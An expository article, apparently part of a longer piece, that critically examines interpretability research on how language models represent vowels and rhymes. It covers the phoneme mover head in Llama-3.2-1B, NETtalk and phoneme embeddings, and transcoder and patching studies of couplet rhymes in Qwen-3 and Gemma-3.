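Some vowels are out of place. /a/ is a low front vowel and should have one of the highest PC2 values among the front vowels, but its value is small, which puts it at the high-vowel end of the group. /ɪ/, the vowel of "bit", has an unusually large PC1 value for a vowel that is slightly less front than /i/. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that such exceptions come from how English uses these sounds, and point out that the sounds often occur in diphthongs.

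That suggestion is reasonable for /a/, which occurs in American English mainly in diphthongs. If the dictionary labels split the vowel of "night" into /a/ and /ɪ/, the probe learned its row for /a/ largely from words that also contain /ɪ/, and it may not have separated the two well. Spelling could have the same effect, because the vowel of "night", "time" and "my" is usually written with *i* or *y*, as /ɪ/ and /i/ often are. Retraining the probe with each diphthong as a single label would test the diphthong explanation but not the spelling one.

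McLaughlin and colleagues also redrew the IPA chart so that vowels that fall along straight lines on the PCA map also do so on the chart. They say the new chart isn't necessarily a complete account of how Llama represents sound, but they take it as evidence of "a robust internal vowel model" that differs from the human one. This makes the claim hard to test. If agreement with the IPA chart is evidence that Llama has a vowel model, and disagreement is evidence that its model differs from the human one, almost any arrangement would support the claim.

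### How much of the pattern could be chance?

English has only about a dozen simple vowels, and so few points can look orderly by chance. Suppose four front and four back vowels are placed at random. The chance that a given component ranks both groups perfectly by height, in the same direction, is $2 \times (1/24)^2$, or 1 in 288. If one vowel in each group may be out of place, the chance rises to $2 \times (10/24)^2$, about 35%. A height pattern with exceptions is therefore weak evidence unless someone specifies in advance which exceptions to allow.

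Front and back vowels are less likely to separate by chance. If the vowels were placed at random along a given component, all four front vowels would fall on one side of all four back vowels an average of once in 35 tries, and less often if the central vowels also had to fall between them.

These figures hold only if the component was chosen in advance. McLaughlin and colleagues describe vowels using PC1 and PC2 but consonants using PC2 and PC3, where they found the least noise. Each extra component examined, and each extra property (height, backness, lip rounding, voicing), makes a chance match more likely. The straight lines raise the same problem, since ten vowels form 120 sets of three, and some of these will nearly line up in any scatter of points. McLaughlin and colleagues report no test that compares the map with randomly relabelled ones, and they mapped only one small model.

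As a further check, they put the head's outputs for 2,000 words with a single vowel on the same map, and the outputs clustered around the phoneme vectors of the words' own vowels. To make the two sets overlap, they first multiplied the outputs' coordinates by 25 and added 8 to each. Because this adjustment treats both components alike, it changes the size and position of the whole cloud but not its shape, and it can't reorder the vowels.

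The check is useful because nobody trained the head's outputs to match phoneme labels. Similar clusters in those outputs make it less likely that the map is just a by-product of how the probe fitted its training words. The check would be more convincing with a measurement, such as the share of words whose output lies closest to the phoneme vector of the correct vowel. That measurement would depend on the 25 and the 8, so those would have to come from a separate set of words.

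### A vowel map hidden in English spelling

NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), was a small network that learned to convert written English into phonemes. It received a letter and the three letters on either side of it, and had to output the phoneme for that letter. In the version Rosenberg analysed, each phoneme had its own output unit, so the training signal contained no information about which vowels resemble each other. After training on 16,000 dictionary words, the network got 90% of phonemes right in 1,000 new words.

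For each phoneme, Rosenberg averaged the activity of the network's 80 hidden units, which sit between input and output, and grouped phonemes with similar averages. Vowels separated from nearly all the consonants. Among the vowels, front ones separated from back ones, and then higher ones from lower ones. Consonants grouped mostly by letter. For example, /t/ grouped with the sounds that *t* helps spell in "thin", "this" and "nation".

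He then measured how closely ten simple vowels matched the textbook chart. He reduced the vowel data to three or four factors with a method related to PCA, and used regression to predict each vowel's backness and height from those factors. He repeated the analysis with the network's errors, reasoning that it should confuse neighbouring vowels most often, and then with counts of which letters spell each vowel in a 20,000-word dictionary.

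| Source of the map | Factors | Correlation with backness | Correlation with height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Letter counts | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With only ten vowels to fit, a regression on random factors would typically give a correlation of about 0.6 with three factors and almost 0.7 with four. Rosenberg's significance tests took this into account. Both results for the hidden units were significant, and both results for the errors narrowly missed significance. The letter counts gave a significant result for backness but not for height.

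The count of letters involves no network at all, yet it predicts backness about as well as the hidden units do. The overlap in spelling between two vowels $p$ and $q$ shows why. If $f_p(\ell)$ is the share of cases in which the letter $\ell$ spells $p$, the overlap is

$$s(p,q)=\sum_{\ell}\min\big(f_p(\ell),\,f_q(\ell)\big).$$

The spelling overlap, calculated from Rosenberg's counts, is 96% for the back vowels /u/ and /ʊ/ ("boot" and "book") and 46% for the front vowels /i/ and /ɪ/, but under 4% for /i/ and /u/. English mostly writes high front vowels with *e*, *i* and *y*, and high back vowels with *o* and *u*. /ɛ/ and /æ/ ("bet" and "bat") are neighbours in height but overlap by only 6%, because English almost always spells /ɛ/ with *e* and /æ/ with *a*. Rosenberg suggests that predicting height may take several letters at once.

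A model that had learned only about spelling could therefore produce a map much like Llama's, with backness clearer than height. Llama doesn't receive letters directly as NETtalk did, but the embeddings of many language models contain information about letters. The front-back separation is the hardest part of Llama's map to explain by chance, but spelling explains it better than it explains the rest of the map.

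### Networks trained on phonemes

Later researchers studied phoneme embeddings, the vectors a model learns for individual sounds rather than words. They trained the models on phonemes, or on letters in languages where spelling is close to pronunciation. These models had a much easier task than Llama because their input was already divided into sounds.

Models could learn how vowels are arranged from which sounds occur near each other. Turkish and Finnish are useful for testing this because vowel harmony tends to make the vowels in a word all front or all back. In 1997, Rodd trained tiny networks, with one to four hidden units, on Turkish words spelled letter by letter. The larger networks captured vowel harmony, according to *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?* (2021).

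Silfverberg, Mao and Hulden, in *Sound Analogies with Phoneme Embeddings*, tested whether sounds that phonologists describe similarly also have similar learned vectors. They described each sound in Finnish, Turkish and Spanish by 22 articulatory features, such as "front", "high" and "voiced". For every pair of sounds, they computed how similar the feature lists were and how similar the vectors were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. With vectors from a network trained to inflect words, the correlation was 0.46 for Finnish, 0.42 for Turkish and 0.34 for Spanish. All three were significantly higher than the correlations after randomly reassigning the vectors to the sounds.

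Some departures from the features matched sound patterns in the language. In the Finnish vectors, /t/ and /d/ were parallel to /p/ and /v/, although the features would pair /p/ with /b/. Finnish words alternate the same way, as in *katu* and *kadun* ("street", "of the street") and *apu* and *avun* ("help", "of help"). Llama's misplaced vowels could likewise reflect patterns in English.

In *What do phone embeddings learn about Phonology?*, Kolachina and Magyar (2019) argue that such a correlation does not show that a model has learned a language's sound system. Sounds made in similar ways tend to occur in similar places, so a model that tracks only context will appear to represent articulation. The correlation also depends on the amount of data. For English, it was 0.59 with a dictionary of 135,000 words and 0.13 with one of 4,000.

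They also invented twelve languages with known rules. The simplest has three consonants, five vowels and 3,645 words, every combination its syllable rules allow. Any vowel can replace any other, so nothing in its words could place /i/ closer to /e/ than to /o/. This language still had the highest correlation of the twelve, 0.87. That must come almost entirely from the difference between vowels and consonants, so a high correlation over all phonemes doesn't show how the vowels are arranged.

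The same division appears in other networks. In *Ab Antiquo* (2019), a network learned to reconstruct ancestral words from their modern descendants. Its vectors for French sounds split first into vowels and consonants, then partly into voiced and voiceless pairs. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) trained language models on phonemes and found some familiar groupings, such as /b/ with /p/, but the clusters mostly differed from standard classifications.

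### What a fair test would compute

A test of Llama's map should use only vowels and measure distances in the full space, or on components chosen before anyone looks at the vowels. Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between vowels $i$ and $j$ in the model and $A_{ij}$ their distance on the IPA chart. The test statistic is the correlation $r_{DA}$ between these two distances across all pairs of vowels, of which there are 45 for ten vowels.

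To test whether the correlation is significant, the researcher shuffles the vowel labels on the model's map, recomputes the correlation and repeats this thousands of times. The usual significance formula doesn't apply because, with ten vowels, each one appears in nine pairs, so the distances aren't independent. If only 1% of the shuffled maps match the chart as well as the original does, the arrangement is unlikely to be random. Ten vowels can be relabelled in 3.6 million ways but five in only 120, so even a perfect match among five vowels could hardly have a p-value below 1 in 120.

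Shuffling can't rule out spelling, because a map based on letters isn't random either. For that, the researcher needs a third set of distances, $S_{ij}$, which could be one minus the spelling overlap defined above. The partial correlation

$$r_{DA\cdot S}=\frac{r_{DA}-r_{DS}\,r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DS}^2)(1-r_{AS}^2)}}$$

measures how well the model matches the chart once spelling is taken into account. As an invented example, suppose the model's distances correlate at 0.6 with the chart and 0.8 with spelling, while the chart and spelling correlate at 0.7. The partial correlation is then only 0.09, so the apparent match with the chart would nearly disappear. Single letters are a crude measure, and a careful study would also count combinations such as *ee* and *igh*.

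Llama's vowels could also be compared using acoustic distances. Phoneticians describe vowels by their formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, and the two lowest formants roughly follow height and backness. Acoustic and articulatory distances are therefore so similar that a dozen vowels would probably be too few to show which matched Llama better.

The small number of vowels limits any such test. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) faced the same problem and retrained its small phoneme-based networks from many random starting points to get more vectors for each sound. Retraining a large language model that many times is impractical, but researchers could repeat the test on different models. They could also retrain the phoneme probe on different samples of words, which would at least show how stable each vowel's position is.

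Another test compares the directions between sounds instead of the distances. *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (2017) subtracts the vectors of sounds that differ in one feature, such as /d/ − /t/ and /z/ − /s/ for voicing, and checks whether these differences are more parallel to each other than to differences for other features. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no structure. This test could check the claim about voicing on PC3 and, with pairs such as /i/ − /u/, could also test backness. *[b] = [d]* (2026) applies a related test to models trained on recorded speech, using hundreds of sets of four sounds, and reports that the models support this kind of arithmetic. Running the same test on text-trained models would show how much of that structure depends on training on audio.

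Asking a model about tongue positions would not test the map, because a model can repeat the textbook fact that /i/ is a high front vowel whether or not its vectors for "see" and "sit" are close together. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues report in *Tonguescape* that a language model could explain in words how people produce vowels. A model's mistakes would be more informative. If the map affects how Llama rhymes, the wrong vowels in its unedited predictions should usually be close to the right ones on the map, as Rosenberg expected of NETtalk.

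As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an attempt to draw the same map for another text-trained model. Liao and Shi probed six such models for pronunciation, but their probe doesn't produce a separate vector for each vowel that could be placed on a map.

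## Which parts of the model carry a word's sound to its rhyme?

The vowel map came from the output of one attention head, the phoneme mover head (head 13 of layer 12), at the colon, where the model predicts the rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues found this head by searching for the components that make Llama predict "keen" for "clean" but "back" for "track".

### Swapping one component between two runs

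Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the corresponding vector from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a standard version with three runs. For this pair of words, they would be:

1. Run the model on the prompt with "clean" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "track" and record the scores of the possible answers.
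3. Run it on "track" again, but replace one component's output with the one saved from "clean".

If the last run moves towards "keen", the replaced component carries information about the given word that affects the answer. McLaughlin and colleagues searched all 528 components of Llama-3.2-1B this way, covering the 32 attention heads and one MLP in each of its sixteen layers.

The measure uses the model's token scores, known as logits. Let $D = s_{\text{keen}} - s_{\text{back}}$ be the lead of "keen" over "back". The normalized logit difference is

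$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{track}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{track}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patched run prefers "keen" as strongly as the "clean" run. McLaughlin and colleagues don't give a formula or say which run received the patch, so this is the usual definition, which may differ from theirs.

Patching head 13 of layer 12, one of 512 heads, can move the model about halfway from one rhyme to the other. The head scored 0.48, averaged over pairs of words that don't rhyme with each other. The next component scored 0.19, and the mean was 0.002. For example, suppose "keen" leads "back" by 8 in the "clean" run and trails it by 8 in the "track" run. A score of 0.48 puts the lead of "keen" after patching at $-8 + 0.48 \times 16 = -0.32$, so "back" is still slightly ahead.

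The difference between the scores for "keen" and "back" could grow because the score for "keen" rises or because the score for "back" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend checking each answer's score separately, since a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the difference. The patch here both removes what the head copied from "track" and adds what it copied from "clean".

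Patching also doesn't show that the head carries sound. "Clean" and "track" differ in meaning and spelling too, so a head that copied the whole word's identity and left later layers to find a rhyme could score just as high. A stricter test would patch in the head's output from "bean" instead of "clean". If the head carries only the rhyming part of a word, "keen" should gain about as much from either word.

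### Reading the head's output as words

To see what the head copies, McLaughlin and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final output. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. If $r$ is the vector that the head adds at the colon and $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, the lens gives each token the score

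$$s_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(r),$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. This skips the layers between the head and the output, so the scores show which tokens the head promotes directly. They don't show how later layers use the same vector.

In the three examples McLaughlin and colleagues show, the head attends from the colon to the given word, and the tokens it promotes sound roughly like that word. Some of these tokens are in other scripts, including an Arabic token read as "sh" for "plush", a Hindi token read as "een" for "clean", and a Japanese token read as "bu" for "grab".

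This supports the idea that the head carries sound, but it is weaker evidence about vowels. "Sh" has no vowel, "bu" shares only its consonant with "grab", and only "een" matches both the vowel and the consonant of the rhyme. The map provides better evidence about vowels, because the head's outputs for 2,000 words clustered by vowel.

The head compresses what it reads into 64 numbers before writing a full-length vector back to the residual stream. McLaughlin and colleagues checked whether individual numbers represented individual phonemes and found no such pattern. When they kept only the eight highest and eight lowest values and set the rest to zero, the resulting vector still pointed in much the same direction. But the positions of those sixteen values varied from word to word, and each of the 64 positions was kept for at least one word, so the head seems to represent a sound by a combination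 of numbers.

### Arabic, Hindi and Japanese tokens

McLaughlin and colleagues take the tokens in other scripts as clear evidence that Llama represents sound across languages. The tokens could also come from transliteration, which means writing a word in another script. Training text contains many names and loanwords in more than one script, so a model can learn which strings correspond.

Other models do link scripts in this way. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues had Llama-2-13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The logit lens showed the pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* in Latin letters before the Devanagari appeared. *RomanLens* (2025) reports the same kind of intermediate step in translation, including from French into Greek and Arabic.

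A link between the Arabic letter and "sh" could therefore come from matching letters, without any information about how "plush" sounds. Japanese writes "club" as *kurabu*, so "bu" regularly corresponds to a final *b* in English. Such correspondences are based largely on pronunciation, but the head could still map the letters of "grab" to *b*, and then *b* to "bu".

Words with misleading spellings would show whether the head uses sound or only spelling. "Tough" ends in /f/, but its last letters are *gh*, the usual Latin spelling of a different Arabic consonant. If the head promotes the Arabic letter for /f/ when the word is "tough", it must be using more than the spelling.

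The phoneme mover head may promote Arabic and Hindi tokens even when the model answers in English because other heads determine the script. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found five heads in the later layers that could change the script. When they patched those heads throughout the generation of an answer, the output switched from Latin letters to Devanagari in every case tested. Nobody has looked for such heads in the 1B model's rhymes, but if it has similar ones, the phoneme mover head could promote a sound without determining the script.

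The apparent language of a decoded token also depends on the decoding method. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested methods related to the logit lens that are fitted to sample texts. In Ministral-3-8B, fitting on Chinese instead of English texts changed the top token for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for a different sample in the same language. The plain logit lens has no fitted part, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. Still, three examples are too few to judge how often the head promotes foreign tokens that sound right, and McLaughlin and colleagues don't report how many of the promoted foreign tokens sound wrong.

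### Removing three heads at once

Heads 21 and 22 in layer 14 had nearly the same attention patterns as the phoneme mover head. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the outputs of all three to zero (zero ablation), the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token. It produced a first token, typically one letter, and then a second that completed the word. For "plush", for example, it produced "l" and then "ush". Leaving any one of the three heads in place restored the original rhyming ability.

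So the model can do without the phoneme mover head, even though that head had by far the highest patching score. To see why these results are compatible, suppose the lead $D$ is a sum in which head 13 contributes 5, each of the layer-14 heads contributes 2, and everything else contributes 1. With "track" in the prompt, the contributions have the opposite sign.

| Experiment (invented numbers) | Lead of "keen" | Normalized score |
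|---|---|---|
| "Track" run, no patch | −10 | 0 |
| "Track" run, head 13 patched from "clean" | 5 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| "Track" run, one layer-14 head patched from "clean" | 2 − 5 − 2 − 1 = −6 | 0.2 |
| "Clean" run, only one layer-14 head left of the three | 2 + 1 = 3 | – |
| "Clean" run, all three heads removed | 1 | – |

If a rhyme needs a lead of at least 2 to come out as one token, any one of the three heads is enough. Patching gives a low score to a head that could produce the rhyme alone, because the other heads are still promoting "back". Ablating the other heads removes that opposition.

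The real scores of 0.48 and 0.19 are similar to those in the example, though McLaughlin and colleagues don't say which component scored 0.19. The normalized scores in the example add up to 1. The reported mean of 0.002 over 528 components also gives a total of about 1, but the mean is rounded, so the total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3.

Another kind of redundancy involves backups, heads that do little until another head fails. The standard example is a task in which GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main heads that copy the name changed the right name's lead over the other name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backups compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as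 the sum of their separate effects. McLaughlin and colleagues don't report the figures needed to calculate this ratio for Llama.

The order of the layers rules out part of the backup explanation. The phoneme mover head runs before the two heads in layer 14, so it can't compensate for their removal, yet the model still rhymed normally when only the phoneme mover head was left of the three. The layer-14 heads could still be compensating for the loss of the phoneme mover head.

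In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backups switch on at all. They weakened and then reversed a signal in steps and measured how later components responded. Across four models, 68 of 81 later directions were reliably coupled to the signal, and their contributions changed roughly in proportion to it. Many had opposed the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also reduced their opposition. Scaling down the phoneme mover head in the same way would show whether the layer-14 heads respond gradually, suddenly or not at all.

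Testing heads one at a time can miss redundant ones. In the GPT-2 task, Zhang and Nanda's search found only one of the three main heads that copy the name. For couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports no measurable effect from patching any single head in Gemma-3-27B, but patching five heads together reproduced about three quarters of the full effect.

Heads 21 and 22 of layer 14 are also less independent than they appear, because Llama-3.2-1B shares some weight matrices among groups of four heads and these two are in the same group. They therefore read the same 64 numbers from "plush", although they can weight positions differently and write their results back differently. McLaughlin and colleagues report that all three heads have essentially identical composition scores with earlier heads, and suggest that the three share a common channel. A composition score measures how well one head's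 weights line up with what another head writes. Part of the agreement between the two heads in layer 14 is automatic because they share matrices.

### A second route, possibly through spelling

"Lush" is a correct rhyme for "plush", but McLaughlin and colleagues found mixed results overall when they checked whether the two-token answers rhymed. The prompt contains "plush" as one token, so the model can't copy the token "ush" from it. The ending must come from what the model stores about the letters or sound of "plush", and that information must reach the end of the text through components other than the three removed heads.

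The mixed results would fit a model that finds rhymes by spelling, because reusing a word's last letters works for "plush" but can fail for a word like "tough". Answering "tough" with "dough" would point to spelling, while "stuff" would point to sound. McLaughlin and colleagues give only the "plush" example, so the spelling explanation is a guess.

The split into two tokens might also be a side effect of zero ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning as an activation. The three heads may add something to every answer in this task, such as support for tokens that are complete words, and setting their outputs to zero would also remove that. The model might then begin its answer with a single letter even if information about the sound still reached the colon by another route.

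Replacing each head's output with its average over many rhyming prompts would keep what the prompts share and remove only what depends on the word. If the answers were still two tokens long, the cause would probably be the missing information about the word. Removing three other heads from the same layers would be another useful control, but McLaughlin and colleagues don't report one.

### One hundred runs checked by hand

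McLaughlin and colleagues checked 100 random words by hand, taken from a list of common English vocabulary. For each word, the model passed if its top ten tokens included a correct rhyme. They also judged the head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens under the logit lens contained phonemes similar to the target rhyme.

| | Coherent head output | Incoherent head output |
|---|---|---|
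| Correct rhyme in the model's top ten | 55% | 0% |
| No correct rhyme in the top ten | 25% | 18% |

The four figures add up to 98%, and McLaughlin and colleagues don't explain the two missing runs. If both belonged in the cell with 0%, the pattern would have two exceptions.

The model passed in 69% of the 80 runs with coherent output and in none of the 18 with incoherent output. If coherence had nothing to do with success, the chance of all 18 failing would be under one in a million. With only 18 such runs, though, the true pass rate with incoherent output could still be as high as 15%.

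McLaughlin and colleagues describe coherent output from the head as a prerequisite for success. It does look necessary in these runs, but they only observed the head and didn't change it. Coherent output and successful rhyming could both depend on how well the model stores a word's sound. If the embedding of an unusual word contains little about its pronunciation, the head has nothing coherent to copy, and every other route to a rhyme fails too. Coherent output and success would then occur together even if the head didn't contribute to the rhyme.

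The three-head experiment suggests that the model doesn't need coherent output from the phoneme mover head to rhyme. With that head set to zero, the model kept its ability to rhyme as long as either of the layer-14 heads remained. Coherent output may instead be a sign that sound information is available to several heads at once.

A quarter of all runs produced coherent output but still failed. The criterion is looser than rhyme, because a token read as "sh" could count for "plush" without rhyming with it. The later layers still have to select a complete word. They may also promote tokens unrelated to rhyme, such as a line break or a number, which often start a list after a colon.

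### From an edited embedding to a changed rhyme

When McLaughlin and colleagues swapped the vowel in the embedding of "leet", the predicted rhymes changed. The phoneme mover head is a natural explanation for how the edit could reach the output, but apart from this end-to-end test, they tested only some of the steps between the embedding and the output.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edited embedding → different rhymes | tested | predictions shifted from /i/ to /ɛ/ as the edit grew |
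| The layers before the head keep the new vowel at the word's position | inferred | none reported |
| The head attends from the colon to the word | observed for real words | attention patterns in the three examples |
| The head copies the new vowel to the colon | inferred | for real words, its outputs cluster by vowel |
| The head's output pushes the model towards a rhyme | tested for real words | patching score of 0.48 |
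| The last layers turn that push into a complete word | inferred | coherent output often came without a correct rhyme |

A researcher could easily check the inferred link at the head by editing "leet", recording the head's output and reading it with the logit lens. If the explanation is right, the tokens it promotes should shift from /i/ to /ɛ/ at about the same edit strength as the final predictions do.

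That would show that the new vowel reaches the head, but not that the changed rhyme depends on the head. To test that, the researcher would run the edited "leet" while holding all three heads at their outputs for the unedited word. If the rhymes went back to /i/, the vowel change would have to travel through those heads, but if the rhymes stayed with /ɛ/, other components could carry it. Holding only the phoneme mover head fixed wouldn't be enough, because the two heads in layer 14 could still bring the new vowel to the colon.

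The same recording would help explain the unexpected /i/ in the rhymes for "store". If a small edit makes the head promote tokens with /i/, the /i/ probably arises in the embedding or the layers before the head. If the head's output goes from /o/ to /ɛ/ without passing through /i/, some other part of the model must be promoting words with /i/, perhaps the last few layers.

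## Where does a model hold the rhyme of a couplet, and as which sounds?

Given a prompt such as "words that rhyme with clean:", a model has to produce a rhyme immediately, but in a couplet it has to write most of a line first. It must therefore either carry the sound of the first line's last word forward or retrieve it when the second line is nearly finished. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models mostly retrieve it late, and that they represent the rhyme's vowel and final consonant separately.

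### Rhymes that are half right

To measure how well the models rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on varied topics and asked each model for the next line. They looked up the last word of each line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and compared the vowels and final consonants. Qwen-3 14B gave a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel (assonance) about 80% of the time. About one line in five therefore matched the vowel but not the final consonants.

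They print five first lines with each model's answer. These are the last words for three of the models:

| Line one ends in | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 8B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | doubt | undo | fruit |
| breath | reach | tread | death |
| trees | breeze | breeze | decreases |
| spring | song | sing | clung |
| light | day | night | night |

Several of the failures match part of the rhyme. "Undo" and "tread" match only the vowel, while "doubt", "song" and "clung" match only the final consonant. A model that stored the two sounds separately would sometimes lose one and keep the other. Five couplets can only illustrate this, though, and "song" and "clung" also share the letters *ng* with "spring", so those matches may come from spelling.

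### One feature for the vowel, another for the consonant

Hanna and Ameisen studied the inside of the models with transcoders, as they did for "a" and "an". A transcoder takes the input $h$ of one layer's MLP and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\hat m$ approximates the MLP's output. For Qwen-3, $z$ has 163,840 entries per layer, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Each entry is a feature. To work out what a feature represents, Hanna and Ameisen look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens it makes more likely.

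Qwen-3 represents the rhyme of "stayed" with one feature for the vowel /eɪ/ and another for the final /d/. The tokens that activate such features most strongly tend to be word fragments. These fragments can spell the same sound in several ways, some nonstandard, so the vowel feature doesn't just detect the letters *ay*.

The transcoders were trained to reproduce the MLP's output without phoneme labels, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues' probe had to return a separate direction for each labelled phoneme. The split between vowel and consonant is therefore more informative when it appears in a transcoder. But transcoder training also rewards using few features at a time, and about 40 phoneme features could describe hundreds of English rhymes. Some of the separation could therefore come from the transcoder rather than from Qwen-3.

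Words with misleading spellings would test the features further. "Said" ends in the same three letters as "laid" but has the vowel /ɛ/, so a feature for /eɪ/ should stay inactive on it. Hanna and Ameisen don't report such a test. To pick out rhyme features automatically, they required that a feature's ten most activating tokens all be shorter than five characters, that no more than five be the same word, and that at least seven start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. They estimate that this rule rarely picks a wrong feature but misses a fair number of right ones.

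### From "stayed" to "laid"

One of the couplets begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen-3 14B continues it with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". To explain the choice of "laid", Hanna and Ameisen replaced the MLPs with transcoders and held the attention weights fixed at their values for this text. They also fixed the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. Each feature's activity then becomes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, which makes it possible to calculate how much each one adds directly to the score of "laid". The result was this sequence:

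1. At the end of the first line, features for the end of a line of poetry are active, along with the features for /eɪ/ and /d/.
2. The model begins the second line with little influence from the rhyme.
3. About halfway through that line, features for an approaching line end become active.
4. Attention heads now put weight on the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features to the current position.
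5. The copied features stay active until the model produces "laid". End-of-line features then lead it to close the line.

The calculation treats the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the heads attend to earlier tokens in step 4. Hanna and Ameisen tested that step by changing features while the model was writing. They used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

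| Change | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-line features × 5 | early in line two | the line ended too soon |
| End-of-line features × −5 | after line two was complete | the model kept writing |
| End-of-line features × −5 | end of line one | under 20% of lines still rhymed |
| Near-end features × 5 | early in line two | the rhyme came more than two tokens early |
| Near-end features × −5 | throughout line two | under 20% of lines still rhymed |
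| Attention of five heads moved away from the end of line one | throughout line two | accuracy fell, but stayed 20 to 30 points higher than in the row above |

The accuracy figures apply to models larger than 0.6B parameters. Strengthening the near-end features sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening the features left the text otherwise fluent, so general damage probably doesn't explain the lost rhymes.

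The five heads in the last row function much like the phoneme mover head in Llama-3.2-1B. Moving their attention did less harm than reversing the near-end features, which suggests that other heads also carry information about the rhyme.

### Replacing one rhyme with another

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme itself. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the active rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features from a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their normal strength. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced a perfect rhyme for the new sound about 40% of the time, or as much as 60% if assonant rhymes are included.

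Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the models' ordinary accuracy of around 60%. That comparison makes the edit look too successful, because they edited only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so accuracy on those couplets would have been 100% without the edit. However, the new sound may have been harder to rhyme than the old one in some cases, which would make the edit look less successful.

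The edit produced the right vowel more often than the complete rhyme, but the gap was about 20 points both with and without the edit. Of the unedited lines with the right vowel, 75% (60 in 80) also had the right consonants, compared with about 67% (40 in 60) after the edit. The edit therefore seems to have made wrong consonants only slightly more common. Some consonant features could have failed to take effect, perhaps because the automatic rule missed one, but this would probably explain only a small part of the gap.

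So the gap doesn't show that the two sounds can be edited separately. Hanna and Ameisen always replaced all the rhyme features together. A direct test would replace only the vowel feature of "stayed", say with one for /i/, and count how many of the new rhymes still end in /d/, like "freed" and "seed". It would also help to know how many lines got the new consonant with the wrong vowel. For now, the evidence for separate sounds comes mainly from what activates the features.

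### The last word or the line break?

In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, the rhyme stays at the end of the first line until the model uses it. A model could instead copy the rhyme to the line break and read it from there while writing the second line. Earlier work at Anthropic found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

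They first trained linear probes to predict, from a single vector, the word that the model would go on to use as its rhyme, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 others for testing. For each model, they compared a probe at the line break with a probe at the first token of the second line, and chose the layer where the line-break probe had the largest advantage. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest ones. Choosing the best layer exaggerates the advantage a little, but probably not enough to explain 38 points.

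The larger models therefore have information about the rhyme at the line break. This might only be information about the first line's last word, since a probe that can detect "fright" can learn that "night" is a likely rhyme. Ma and Rui point out that attention from the line break to the last word would bring that information to the line break even if no later computation used it.

To test whether the models use it, they patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ends in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" in the other. They replaced the activations at one position in the "fright" run with those from the "fear" run and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". In one patched run, the model ended its line with "hoped that someone would appear". The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a change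 of rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of topic.

The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

A patch at the line break had much effect only in Gemma-3-27B, and the models not shown stayed at or below 7%. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. For Qwen3, the result agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, in which the second line gets its rhyme directly from the end of the first.

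### The shift around layer 30

When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the position where a patch could switch the rhyme depended on the layer. In the early layers, patching the last word usually switched the rhyme, while patching the line break did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose. The line-break effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines rhymed with the new word (95% interval 48–78%).

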